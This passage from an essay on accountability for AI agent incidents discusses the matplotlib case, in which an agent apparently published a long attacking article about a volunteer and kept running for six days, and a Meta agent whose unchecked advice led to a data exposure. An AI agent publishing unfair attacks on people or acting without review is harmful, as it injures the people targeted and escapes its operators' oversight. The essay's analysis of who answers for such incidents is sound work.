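Someone might object that naming a person who could not have foreseen what an agent would do assigns blame without making the next incident any less likely. The matplotlib case gives this some support. The operator claimed not to know why the agent had attacked Shambaugh. Shambaugh found the agent's personality file remarkably ordinary, with none of the elaborate tricks used to get round a model's safety training. A person who read it beforehand might have expected the agent to be rude, but probably not to write a long article about a volunteer.

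However, the operator did not need to foresee this particular article. An agent that blogs often, has instructions not to back down and never asks before replying is likely to publish something unfair eventually. Newspaper editors can't predict which article will defame someone either, but they still have good reason to read articles before publication.

The operator's foresight matters even less for what happened next. Once the agent had reported the criticism, the operator could have read the post, taken it down and stopped the agent, but the agent kept running for six more days. If Shambaugh had known whom to contact, he could have asked the operator to do these things on the first day, even if the operator had done nothing wrong until then. Accountability includes having to explain an action and put it right, so it can be useful where punishment would be unfair.

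The objection is stronger against Meta's response. Clayton pointed to the engineer who followed the advice and was the last person who could have prevented the exposure. That engineer may have been careless, but somebody else will make a similar mistake if the agent can still post unchecked answers and one change can still expose so much data. Meta built the agent and controls access to the data, so it is in the best position to fix both problems. It also owes its users that protection even if no employee could have foreseen the failure. Blaming the engineer could also make the next incident harder to investigate if colleagues leave their mistakes out of the record, as the nurses in Kaasbøll's hospital study did.
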